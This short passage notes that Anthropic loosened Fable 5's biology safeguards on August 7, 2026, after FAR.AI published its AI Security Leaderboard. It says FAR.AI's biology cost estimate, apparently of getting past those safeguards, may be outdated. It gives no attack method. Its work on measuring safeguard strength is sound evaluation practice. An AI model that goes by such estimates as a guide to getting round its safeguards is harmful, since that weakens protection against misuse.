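The last reason applies even when the change is sensible. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on August 7, 2026, nine days after FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The biology part of FAR.AI's cost estimate for Fable 5 therefore describes the older, stricter boundary, and only a new test can show whether the estimate still holds.
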